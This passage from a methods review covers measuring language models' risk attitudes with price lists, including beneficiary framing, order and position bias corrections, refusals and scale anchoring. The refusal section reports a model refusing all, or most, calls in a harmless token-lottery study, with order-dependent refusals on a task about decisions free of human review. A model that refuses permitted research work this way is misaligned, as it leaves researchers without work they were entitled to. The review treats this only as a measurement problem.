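Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether it matters who receives the payoff. They used the token lottery described earlier, a choice between a certain amount and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing, and varied only whether the model chose for itself, for a human or for another language model. When it chose for someone else, the prompt asked it to estimate what that person or system would prefer. At this stage the tokens had no stated use.

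The first three columns of figures are the certainty equivalents in tokens. The last two are CRRA coefficients calculated from them with the formula given earlier.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI | r, itself | r, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
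| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A risk-neutral model produces a value of 9.50 if it chooses the lottery over 9 certain tokens and takes the certain amount when the two are tied at 10. The list is therefore too coarse to distinguish the corresponding r of 0.07 from zero.

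To separate real shifts from noise, the analysis compared how often each model chose the certain option in each row, combined the differences across rows, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Five of the nine models passed. Claude Opus 5, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 treated all three beneficiaries differently, while GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed only when they chose for a human. All five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. Claude Opus 5 was more careful with its own tokens than with another AI's, while Llama and Kimi were less careful with their own.

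The prompt changed both who bears the loss and whose preferences the model should follow, so the result has two possible explanations. The model may become more cautious when a person bears the loss, or it may be predicting that the person is risk averse, as most people are. A prompt that names a human beneficiary but asks the model to use its own judgment would help separate these explanations.

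### Giving the tokens a use

In the next stage, Mikaelson and colleagues added a short explanation of what the final token count would determine. For the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant either extra GPU cores (the processors that AI systems run on) or stronger steering of its future responses toward helpful and aligned behaviour. The prompt gave no exchange rate for either. For a human, each token was worth $10.

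Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain-token version, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them toward the certain amount. The other two shifted slightly toward the lottery, by 0.39 tokens for Kimi K3 when it chose for a human and the tokens were worth money, and by 0.14 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro when another AI stood to gain GPU cores.

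Most of the shifts were small. Only two exceeded one token, the distance between neighbouring rows. Both came from Claude Opus 5 when steering was at stake, and they measured 1.06 tokens for itself and 1.18 for another AI. The count of eight includes Qwen3-8B, whose only reliable shift was a tenth of a token. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the stakes.

| Model | Shift toward caution, from its own plain tokens to a human's money |
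|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 |

The effects of the beneficiary and the consequence are roughly additive. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, naming a human accounts for 0.39 of the full 1.06 tokens, and attaching money accounts for the other 0.67.

These descriptions do not replace payment, because with payment a careless answer can lose the participant money, whereas a sentence about GPU cores only changes what the model reads. The researchers did not try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the payoffs. Describing a consequence also introduces a new good, so the coefficient may reflect how useful extra cores are as well as the attitude to risk. An experimenter should include a consequence if the study is about that consequence, and otherwise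 report the result for plain tokens or money.

### Name the beneficiary in the prompt

A risk-aversion coefficient is ambiguous unless the study states whose payoff it concerns. In Holt and Laury's classification, Kimi K3 is risk neutral when it chooses for itself (r = 0.06) and slightly risk averse when it chooses for a human (r = 0.27). Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 also go from risk neutral to slightly risk averse.

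If the prompt doesn't say who the beneficiary is, the model may make its own assumption. Mikaelson and colleagues read Llama 4 Maverick's written reasoning on gambles presented without a scenario. They found that the model treated the decision maker's risk preference as unspecified and picked a default, which varied with the stakes. When a scenario specified a decision maker and a purpose, the model was close to risk neutral in 20 of 21 cases. These choices are consistent with the written reasoning, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model decides.

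The prompt should also make clear whose attitude to risk applies. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which should copy their user's attitude, from agents that work like off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets. "Choose the option this user would prefer" suits a proxy, while "Choose the option you judge better for this user" suits a tool. A study of an agent that will handle a customer's money should use the wording closest to that agent's actual instructions. It can also add a run in which the model chooses on its own behalf, to show how much its choices depend on who benefits.

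### Does the model recognise the task?

Models' training data probably included the Holt-Laury list and its textbook answer, but the closest published test of whether models recognise such an experiment used a coordination game, in which two players earn points by choosing the same letter. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any existing social science model or theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Fewer could predict how a population of players would eventually behave.

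An experimenter can also ask a model whether it recognizes a price list. The question belongs after the choice or in a fresh context, because asking it first would cue the textbook answer. A positive reply shows that the model can name the task when asked, but not that it relied on this knowledge while choosing. The experimenter can test whether it did by disguising the list. If the model then recognizes the task less often but its choice curve stays the same, recall probably did not produce the curve.

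Changing the payoffs is a more direct test, provided the textbook answer changes too. Suppose the risky option's higher payoff falls from $3.85 to $2.80 and everything else stays the same. The safe option then has the higher expected value in row 6 ($1.84 against $1.72), and the risky option has the higher expected value in row 7 ($1.99 against $1.88). A risk-neutral chooser therefore makes six safe choices instead of four. A model that makes four on both lists is probably repeating the published pattern.

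A model that has read many explanations of price lists may know what experimenters look for even when the amounts are new. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examines a widely used knowledge test and concludes that rewording counters word-for-word memorisation, but that countering knowledge spread across many documents requires genuinely new material. Barrie and Törnberg likewise doubt that disguising a game would hide its structure.

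Changing the cover story tests whether a model's choices depend on recognising a laboratory task. The added sentences in the stability study included six cover stories, such as a study of AI risk preferences, a study of reading comprehension and a gambling simulation. That study's near-zero results for three frontier models exclude the most divergent fifth of the versions, which could hide a strong reaction to a few cover stories. A study of recognition should therefore report results for each cover story separately.

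*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter method and applies it to seven tasks, including a lottery choice. It fits a predictive model to choices made under some descriptions of a task, then tests the predictions on a description left out of the fitting. The benchmark is a second predictive model fitted to the left-out description. For a price list, the method would test whether the choice curve from several cover stories predicts choices under a new one. The new story should keep the payoffs in money, because changing them to crop yields or survival times introduces other reasons for cautious choices.

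Memorisation affects a comparison between two prompts less than it affects a single coefficient. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with exam questions, uses the same task in both conditions so that whatever the model memorised about it cancels out. Comparing beneficiaries has the same advantage, but only if memorisation affects both prompts equally. A model that gave the same memorised answer whoever the beneficiary was would also show no difference between them, so a difference of zero is not evidence that memorisation played no part.

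### When the model does not answer

Wang and colleagues count an answer as invalid if the model refuses, ignores the required format, or gives a value outside the permitted range. Researchers usually discard such answers and keep sampling until they have enough valid ones, and only four of the twelve studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many they had discarded. This does little harm when invalid answers are rare. In their own division task, only one of the four models produced any, and only in one of its 100 simulations with risky payoffs.

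Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so often. It refused every call in which it chose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, and 69% of calls in which it chose plain tokens for a human. It also refused up to a third of calls for some gambles presented without context. Claude Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls with the same prompts.

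One task asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a guaranteed number of decisions it could make without human review and a gamble between a high number and a low one. It refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the guaranteed option did. The options were the same, so the researchers suspect that the wording triggered the refusals. They could not investigate further because the safety filter gave no reason.

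Missing answers like these can bias the switching point. Suppose an experimenter presents each row of the token list 100 times in each order, and the model tends to choose whichever option comes first. If it refuses at the rates just described, the experimenter gets 99 answers per row when the certain amount comes first and 11 when the lottery does. The table shows how often the model chooses the certain amount.

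| Certain amount | Certain amount first | Lottery first | Average of the two orders | All surviving answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tokens | 50% | 10% | 30% | 46% |
| 10 tokens | 70% | 30% | 50% | 66% |
| 11 tokens | 90% | 50% | 70% | 86% |

The choice curve crosses 50% at 10 tokens when both orders have equal weight, which indicates risk neutrality. Nine out of ten of the pooled answers come from prompts that put the certain amount first, and the pooled curve crosses 50% at about 9.2 tokens. This raises the estimated risk-aversion coefficient from 0 to about 0.11, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

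One can correct this error by estimating the certainty equivalent separately for each order and averaging the two estimates, or by collecting a fixed number of valid answers in each order. Foster collects 40 valid replies for every version of a prompt, and discards a temperature setting if fewer than 95% of replies in a first batch are valid.

Neither remedy helps if refusal depends on what the model would have chosen. If a model would take the lottery in 50 of 100 calls for a row but refuses in half of those 50, the experimenter sees 50 certain choices and 25 lotteries, so the model appears to choose the certain option 67% of the time. More sampling reproduces the same 67%. The experimenter should instead calculate the result twice, counting every refusal first as a certain choice and then as a lottery. In this example, the certain option's share lies between 50% and 75%. When 89% of answers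 are missing, the range is so wide that the study has no usable estimate for that order.

Excluding whole conditions can have a similar effect. Mikaelson and colleagues leave a condition out of their overall risk profiles if its certainty equivalent falls at the end of the list. This avoids false precision, but it also removes the strongest attitudes, such as that of a model that takes the certain amount in every row.

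A study should report the number of calls, refusals and unreadable answers for each row, option order and beneficiary, and count blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals written by the model. It should also report how often the experimenter retried failed calls. For models whose scores are available, Buchanan and Foster propose a completeness index, the total probability on the permitted answers. This index can reveal a problem before any sampling. If rewording the prompt reduces refusals, the experimenter should report the new wording as a separate version of the task and rerun every beneficiary with it.

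## Measuring and cancelling position and order bias

Holt and Laury's list has the safe option on the left in all ten rows. A language model that favours the first option will therefore choose the safe option more often, and the analyst will record this order bias as risk aversion.

Three features of the layout can bias a model's choices: the order of the two options in the text, their labels, and, when the model sees several rows together, whether the certain amounts rise, fall or are shuffled. A model may favour the option labelled A wherever it appears. The term position bias covers both the place in the text and the label, because most experiments put option A first and so cannot separate their effects.

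### A model that always answers "A"

Suppose a model answers "A" to every question regardless of the options. On the Holt-Laury list, it makes ten safe choices when A is the safe option and none when A is the risky one. Averaging the two counts gives five safe choices.

| Layout | Safe choices | Interval of r | Holt and Laury's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option is A | 10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed |
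| Safe option is B | 0 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving |
| Average of the two | 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse |

The average is plausible for a mildly cautious chooser, although the model has no preference at all. A risk-neutral chooser makes four safe choices on this list, while a model that answers without reading averages five of the ten. On the eleven-row token list of Mikaelson and colleagues, the same model would average 5.5 certain choices. A risk-neutral chooser makes five or six there, depending on how it breaks the tie at 10 tokens, so the model would appear risk-neutral.

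Randomizing the option order in each row does not solve the problem of position bias. If a model chooses only by position, its number of safe choices then behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and falls between three and seven in 89% of passes. The bias is visible in the choice curve, which stays at 50% in every row. Even in the dominance row, the model takes $2.00 over $3.85 half the time. Researchers who use counterbalancing, which means presenting every row equally often in both option orders, therefore need to check the whole curve as well as the count.

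### Separating the preference from the bias

The correction works on log-odds. If a model chooses the safe option with probability p, the log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at an even split and positive when the safe option is more likely. Let g be the log-odds the model would have if the layout had no effect, and let b be the push towards the first option. Then

log-odds when the safe option is first: L₁ = g + b

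log-odds when the safe option is second: L₂ = g − b

and so

g = (L₁ + L₂)/2 and b = (L₁ − L₂)/2.

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives the preference, g, and half their difference gives the bias, b. Suppose a model chooses the safe option in 45 of 50 calls when it comes first and in 15 of 50 when it comes second. The log-odds are ln(45/5) = 2.20 and ln(15/35) = −0.85, so g is 0.67 and b is 1.52. Without the bias, the model would choose the safe option about 66% of the time. Buchanan and Foster apply the same correction to their portfolio choices, running every menu a second time with the two portfolios swapped.

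A simpler method is to average the two probabilities, here 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. This keeps the switching point in the right place, because at g = 0 the two probabilities add up to one and so average 50%. Everywhere else, averaging pulls the curve towards 50%. With g = 1 and b = 2, for example, the probabilities are 95% and 27%, which average 61%, while the unbiased figure is 73%.

The next table applies this to part of the token list. The model's true certainty equivalent is 10 tokens, each extra token adds 1 to the log-odds of taking the certain amount, and b is 2 throughout.

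| Certain amount | Certain amount first | Lottery first | Average | Corrected by log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 27% | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| 8 tokens | 50% | 2% | 26% | 12% |
| 9 tokens | 73% | 5% | 39% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 tokens | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| 12 tokens | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
| 13 tokens | 99% | 73% | 86% | 95% |

A study with the certain amount always first would find a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens and a coefficient of 0.24. With the lottery always first, it would find 12 tokens and −0.36. Both remaining columns cross 50% at 10 tokens, so averaging is enough for estimating the certainty equivalent. A study that also uses the curve's steepness to judge how decisive the model is needs the log-odds, because averaging makes a decisive model with a strong position bias look hesitant.

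Log-odds become infinite when a model gives the same answer in all 50 calls. Adding half an answer to each side before taking the logarithm avoids this. Another solution is to fit one logistic regression to all the calls:

log-odds of the certain amount = s(c − c*) + bz

Here c is the certain amount in the row, c* is the certainty equivalent, s is the steepness, and z is +1 when the certain amount comes first and −1 when it comes second. The ratio b/s expresses the bias in tokens. In the table it is 2, so putting an option first has the same effect as adding two tokens to its value.

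Counterbalancing removes the error caused by position bias, but the bias still makes the estimate less precise. With 50 answers in each order and no bias, the standard error of g at the switching point is 0.20. With b = 2 it is 0.31, because answers give less information about the log-odds when the choice probabilities are near 88% and 12% than when they are near 50%. Reducing the standard error to 0.20 would take about 2.4 times as many calls.

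### Why the rows near the switching point are the most exposed

Swapping the options changes the model's more likely choice only when b is larger in magnitude than g. A moderate bias therefore doesn't change that choice far from the switching point, where g is large, but even a tiny bias determines it at the switching point, where g is zero.

Buchanan and Foster measured how often position decided the choice in seven open-weight models. They used three types of menu. In dominance menus, one portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower risk. In trade-off menus, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk. In equal-utility menus, the two portfolios were worth the same according to the estimated utility function. Each model saw 180 menus of each type twice, with the portfolios' positions swapped the second time. They counted position as decisive when the model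 chose the same slot both times.

Position decided none of the 1,260 dominance comparisons, 14% of the trade-off comparisons and 42% of the equal-utility comparisons. After correction for position, the average strength of preference was 6.1 log-odds on dominance menus, 4.2 on trade-off menus and 1.8 on equal-utility menus.

The table gives the results by model. The last two columns come from a separate set of menus that the researchers used to estimate risk aversion. The final column divides b by the model's weight on expected return, which gives the value of the first position in percentage points of return.

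| Model | Decided by position, trade-off | Decided by position, equal utility | b | Worth of first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 16% | 39% | 1.38 | 2.2 points |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 20% | 53% | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4% | 36% | −0.57 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 9% | 43% | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 18% | 27% | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 14% | 38% | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 15% | 59% | 0.59 | 3.6 |

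Gemma 4 favoured the second option, and the other six models favoured the first. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the smallest bias in log-odds but the largest in percentage points of return, because its choices responded only weakly to returns. Biases in log-odds are therefore hard to compare across models unless the study also converts them into payoffs.

Buchanan and Foster say in their main text that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios, where either choice gives the same outcome. The 14% on trade-off menus contradicts this, because the portfolios on those menus differ.

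A dominance row catches a model that always answers "A", but it doesn't rule out other order effects. All seven models here passed every dominance comparison in both layouts. A model can do the same on the Holt-Laury list even when the layout partly determines its switching point.

### When the correction fails

#### The bias changes from row to row

The size and direction of a model's position bias can depend on which menus it sees. Buchanan and Foster estimated b for Qwen 3 (8B) as 0.30 on menus chosen for statistical efficiency, but their estimates averaged −0.99 over ten random sets of menus from the same grid of portfolios.

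Half the sum of the log-odds still gives the right g in each row, because both orders of a row share the same b. Shortcuts that assume one b for the whole list give wrong answers when b varies. One is to find the certainty equivalent separately in each order and average the two. Suppose the true value is 10 tokens and s is 1, as before, but b is 2 at 10 tokens and grows by 0.5 with each further token. With the certain amount listed first, the curve crosses 50% at 8.67 tokens, and with the lottery listed first, it crosses at 14. The average is 11.33, which is 1.33 tokens too high. The regression above has the same weakness unless the analyst lets b vary with c.

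An experimenter also cannot measure b once, on a row with two identical options, and subtract it from the other rows, because b can differ between menus. When both options were the same portfolio, Qwen 3 (14B) favoured one label by at least 7.6 log-odds on average, based on Buchanan and Foster's index of how evenly it split its choices. On their estimation menus, the figure was 1.38.

#### The bias differs between the two orders

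Half the sum equals the preference g only if the safe and risky options gain equally from coming first. If the safe option gains b₁ and the risky option gains b₂, half the sum is g + (b₁ − b₂)/2, and an experiment with only two orders cannot separate the extra term from g.

Option order could affect choices if the first option sets the reference point. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that people are strongly loss-averse when a question asks them to give up a sure amount for a gamble, and expect similar framing effects in language models. A model might treat a sure amount listed first as a possession to give up, but might not treat a gamble listed first the same way. Counterbalancing alone does not remove this risk, but wording that presents both options as equally available reduces it.

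#### The label follows the option

If the first option is always labelled A and the two lotteries swap positions, b combines the effects of position and letter, and g is still correct. The estimate of g is wrong if the safe option keeps the letter A when its position changes, because any preference for that letter then favors the safe option in both orders and does not cancel.

Four layouts separate the effects of position and label. Let p be the effect of an option being listed first and q the effect of it being labelled A. The last column uses g = 0.4, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5.

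| Place of the safe option | Its label | Log-odds of the safe option | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | g + p + q | 1.8 |
| First | B | g + p − q | 0.8 |
| Second | A | g − p + q | 0.0 |
| Second | B | g − p − q | −1.0 |

The average of all four is g. Half the difference between the average of the two "first" layouts and the average of the two "second" layouts is p, and the same calculation for the A and B layouts gives q. An experimenter who used only the two layouts in which the safe option is A would get (1.8 + 0.0)/2 = 0.9, which is more than double the true preference.

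Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference in their results. This suggests that an option's position matters more than its label, at least in their task. With open-weight models, one letter may correspond to several tokens, for example with and without a leading space. Leaving some of them out can produce what looks like a label effect, so Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all of them.

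#### The bias hides the preference

If a model answers "A" in all 50 calls of both orders, the estimate of g is zero, but the model may still have a preference. We can infer only that b is larger than g. Sampling more answers helps little when the bias is very strong. Reading the scores of an open-weight model can still reveal a preference, because the scores may differ between the two orders even when the chosen letter does not.

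### How much option order matters in different models

On the token list, Mikaelson and colleagues found that swapping the options moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.950 tokens but did not move those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the bias is the same in every row, each order shifts Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.475 tokens from its corrected value. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself. Raising that by 0.475 gives a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.06, which is "risk neutral" in Holt and Laury's terms, and lowering it by the same amount gives 0.18, which is "slightly risk averse".

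As with presentation, the three zeros do not rule out a small bias. They show, however, that GPT-5.6 Sol, which switches between 9 and 10 tokens, does not break the tie at 10 by taking the first option. If it did, its certainty equivalent would have been 9.5 in one order and 10.5 in the other.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide among 20 models. They used three pairs of lotteries, framed as gains and as losses, and asked each question ten times in each order. Their measure of order consistency is one minus the average change in the probability of choosing a given lottery when the two lotteries swap positions, so a model that always answers "A" scores zero. Order had almost no effect on reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but strongly affected conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash.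 The 360 human participants were closer to the reasoning models.

Ge and colleagues compared related open-weight models and traced the divide mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. The reasoning models also chose much as an expected-value maximiser would. A maximiser has a clear answer even when the options are close. In one pair, for example, a 33% chance of 100 has an expected value of 33, and a 34% chance of 96 has an expected value of 32.64. A large g may therefore explain the stability, and the bias could return on rows where the expected values are equal. Three pairs of lotteries are too few to test this.

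Asking an ordinary model to explain itself before choosing does not have the same effect as training it to reason. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves first, position bias grew in all four. Part of the increase came from choices becoming sharper in general, but the bias also grew when measured in terms of expected return.

| Model | Worth of first position, direct answer | Worth of first position, after written reasoning |
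|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Recent models still show order bias when they have to answer directly. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models, with reasoning turned off, which of two personal qualities a future update should improve. Each pair appeared once in each order. Swapping the options reversed the decision in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5.

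A swap rate reflects both position bias and random sampling, since a model that tossed a coin each time would reverse itself in half of all pairs. Yazan also reports an index that runs from 0, when position makes no difference, to 1, when the model always picks the same slot. It is 0.45 for Claude-Sonnet-5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.6-Terra, so the reversals seem to come mostly from position bias in Claude-Sonnet-5 and mostly from chance in GPT-5.6-Terra. These rates do not carry over to lotteries, because they depend on how many of the choices were close. Yazan scores a reversed pair as a tie. Like averaging probabilities, this creates no false winner but pulls every score towards 50%.

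In some small models, position bias is so strong that nothing else can be measured. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between hotel rooms. They dropped four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, after finding that such models consistently picked the first room regardless of its features, the statistical model fitted their choices poorly, and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

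For the larger models, Reusens and colleagues report a constant for option B. It was −1.98 for Llama 3.3 70B and −2.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both favoured the first room. Dividing each constant by the model's price sensitivity converts the bias into money, and on that measure Gemini's was much smaller despite its larger constant. Being listed first was equivalent to a price cut of roughly HK$960 for Llama and HK$100 for Gemini, for rooms that cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200.

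That study can use the constant to measure position bias because it assigned good and bad features to both rooms at random. In a price list that always puts the safe option in the same slot, the constant would reflect both position bias and the preference for safety.

### Row order and carry-over

Row order matters only when the model sees the whole list or its own earlier answers, which can carry over into the next one.

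Let k be the pull towards repeating the previous choice. The log-odds of choosing the certain amount are then g + k if the model last chose a certain amount and g − k if it last chose the lottery. When the amounts rise from 5 tokens, the model starts with the lottery and switches once g exceeds k. When they fall from 15, it starts with the certain amount and switches once g drops below −k. With a true certainty equivalent of 10, s = 1 and k = 1.5, a model that always gives its more likely answer switches at 11.5 tokens when the amounts rise and at 8.5 when they fall. These switch points convert to coefficients of −0.25 and 0.19.

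The correction has the same form as before. The average of the two switching points gives the certainty equivalent, and half their difference gives k/s, the carry-over in tokens. The Holt-Laury list begins with the rows that favour the safe option, so this kind of carry-over adds safe choices and makes the model look more risk averse.

In the hotel study, Reusens and colleagues tested the effect of earlier choices by adding three past decisions to the prompt. When the user had taken the more expensive room all three times, the amount that models would pay for access to the hotel club rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three decisions for the cheaper room lowered it in all three models. But the prompt described these as the user's choices, and a good assistant should learn from them. A model's own answers to earlier rows give it no information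 about a user, so the effect on a price list could be much smaller.

The shift in Claude Opus 5's answers between joint and separate presentation may partly reflect carry-over, but a joint list also shows the model the range of amounts. Running the joint list once in ascending order and once in descending order changes only the direction.

A model can also carry over the letter instead of the option. If it has written "B" five times, it may write it again whatever B now stands for. If the safe option is A in every row, repeating a letter can't be distinguished from repeating an option. Varying the order of the options from row to row separates the two but makes the table harder to read.

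Shuffling the rows prevents a steady drift in one direction, but each answer can still influence the next, and the model can no longer follow a simple pattern down the page. Shuffled lists should therefore produce more multiple switching. The separate screens in Brown and Healy's experiment also came in random order, which may partly explain why 33% of people switched back.

### A procedure for both orders

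1. Offer two options only. A third answer such as "indifferent" requires six orders instead of two, and Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the original two in all twelve of their models.

2. Choose neutral labels. Two letters with no natural ranking, such as K and R, are better than A and B, and much better than words such as "safe" and "gamble". Each letter should stand for the safe option equally often in each place. If the budget does not allow all four layouts in every row, a pilot on the three or four rows nearest the expected switch will show whether the letter matters.

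3. Collect the same number of valid answers in each order, which also keeps order-dependent refusals from giving one order more weight. Drawing the order at random for each call is less reliable. In 50 calls, the safe option would typically come first between 21 and 29 times, and for a model that always takes the first option this alone moves the row's result between 42% and 58%.

4. Randomise the sequence of calls across rows and orders, so that a change to the model on the provider's side does not fall on one order only. For a joint list, run the rows upwards, downwards and shuffled, and report each switching point.

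5. Calculate g and b in every row from the log-odds, and read the certainty equivalent from the point where g crosses zero.

6. Report b beside the estimate, in log-odds and in tokens or dollars, with its range across the rows and the certainty equivalent from each order. A reader can then see that "9.1 tokens, with 8.6 in one order and 9.6 in the other" describes a less settled preference than 9.1 tokens in both.

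## How the range and spacing of the rows move the switching point

Suppose an experimenter offers a model the same coin flip for 20 tokens on two lists, one with certain amounts from 2 to 12 tokens and the other with certain amounts from 8 to 18. The model should switch at the same amount on both lists. If it switches near 8 tokens on the first and near 10 on the second, this is scale anchoring, a shift in the switching point caused by the range or spacing of the rows.

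In a joint list, a higher range could make a model switch at a higher amount for two reasons. The model may settle near the middle because a moderate answer looks reasonable. It may also treat the end rows as information, since an experimenter who offers as much as 18 tokens presumably thinks someone might turn down 17. A model that sees one row at a time has no range to react to, but the choice of rows still limits the values the estimate can take.

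### Deleting rows from the Holt-Laury list

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, tested the effect of the range with 145 students. They used the ten Holt-Laury rows with payoffs in euros at three times the original dollar amounts, which leaves the cutoffs for r unchanged under CRRA. They also used four shorter lists, each with three rows missing from the top, the bottom or both. Each student answered the full list and some of the shorter ones, so the same person faced the same row in lists with different ranges.

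The table shows the share of safe choices in the four rows that every version included.

| Row | Full list | Without rows 1–3 | Without rows 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 89% | 91% | 80% |
| 6 | 71% | 76% | 58% |
| 7 | 34% | 36% | 18% |

Without the last three rows, people chose the safe option less often in row 6 (p = 0.039) and row 7 (p = 0.0035). Deleting the first three rows had no significant effect.

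Interpolating between rows gives the r at which the group splits evenly. It is about 0.56 on the full list, 0.46 without the last three rows and 0.59 without the first three. All three values fall in the category Holt and Laury call "risk averse". The shift is less than half a row but large enough to matter when a study compares two groups or models that answered different lists.

The last three rows also have the best payoffs, so either their position or their content could have caused the effect. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre repeated the experiment with the rows in reverse order. Deleting the same three rows, now at the top of the page, again lowered the share of safe choices, from 67% to 49% in row 6 and from 31% to 16% in row 7. Position on the page therefore does not explain the effect.

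Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also reject a pull towards the middle. In the middle row of a seven-row list, the share of safe choices ranged from 36% to 97% depending on which rows they had deleted, so people were not simply switching in the middle. But this does not rule out a weaker pull, because the switching point moved in the same direction as the middle of the list. Deleting the last rows moves the middle to an earlier row, and people switched earlier. Deleting the first rows moves it to a later row, and people switched very slightly later.

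A weak pull can be written as a weighted average:

recorded switching point = (1 − λ) × true switching point + λ × middle of the list

Here λ is zero for a chooser who ignores the range and one for a chooser who always switches in the middle. Each deletion moves the middle by 1.5 rows. Deleting the last rows moved the group's switching point by 0.37 rows, which gives a λ of about 0.25, and deleting the first rows moved it by 0.08, which gives a λ of about 0.05. A constant pull toward the middle would have produced equal shifts, so it is at best part of the explanation.

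### Deleting rows from a list of certain amounts

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also tested the effect of deleting rows on a list closer to the one that Mikaelson and colleagues gave to language models. The lottery was a coin flip between €15 and €5, and the certain amount rose from €5 to €15 in ten rows. Deleting rows from this list had no statistically significant effect.

The small differences were nevertheless in the direction that a pull toward the middle row would produce. Interpolated as before, the group's certainty equivalent was €8.85 on the full list, €9.01 without the three lowest amounts and €8.73 without the three highest. The middle row was €11.70 without the lowest amounts and €8.30 without the highest. The certainty equivalents of these two short lists differed by €0.28 and their middle rows by €3.40, which gives a λ of about 0.08.

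With about 83 answers per row in each version, the experiment could have missed a larger effect. In the €8.30 row, for example, deleting the highest amounts raised the share of choices for the certain amount from 29% to 37%, and the margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points. The result is encouraging for lists of certain amounts, but it does not show that they are free of anchoring.

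Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre discuss one theory in which people become more risk averse when the prospects in front of them are better. This fits the Holt-Laury result, because the deleted rows were the best ones. On a list of certain amounts, the theory predicts a lower certainty equivalent when the range is high, whereas a pull towards the middle predicts a higher one. The certainty equivalent was higher, which favours the pull towards the middle, but Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre consider the difference too weak to settle the question.

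### Changing what lies in the middle

In *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) gave price lists to 550 people and manipulated the compromise effect, the extra appeal that an option gains from being near the middle of a set. According to their online appendix, an algorithm chose the second to sixth alternatives separately for each "pull treatment".

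Beauchamp and colleagues are concerned that an analyst who ignores the attraction to the middle of the list will mistake part of it for a risk preference. They therefore estimate a statistical model that includes both. This requires lists with different middles, because with only one list the analyst cannot tell whether a chooser values the lottery at the middle amount or is just drawn to the middle.

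The spacing of the rows can matter even if the end rows stay the same. Consider two lists for the 20-token coin flip:

- 5, 7, 8, **9**, 10, 11 and 15 tokens;
- 5, 9, 10, **11**, 12, 13 and 15 tokens.

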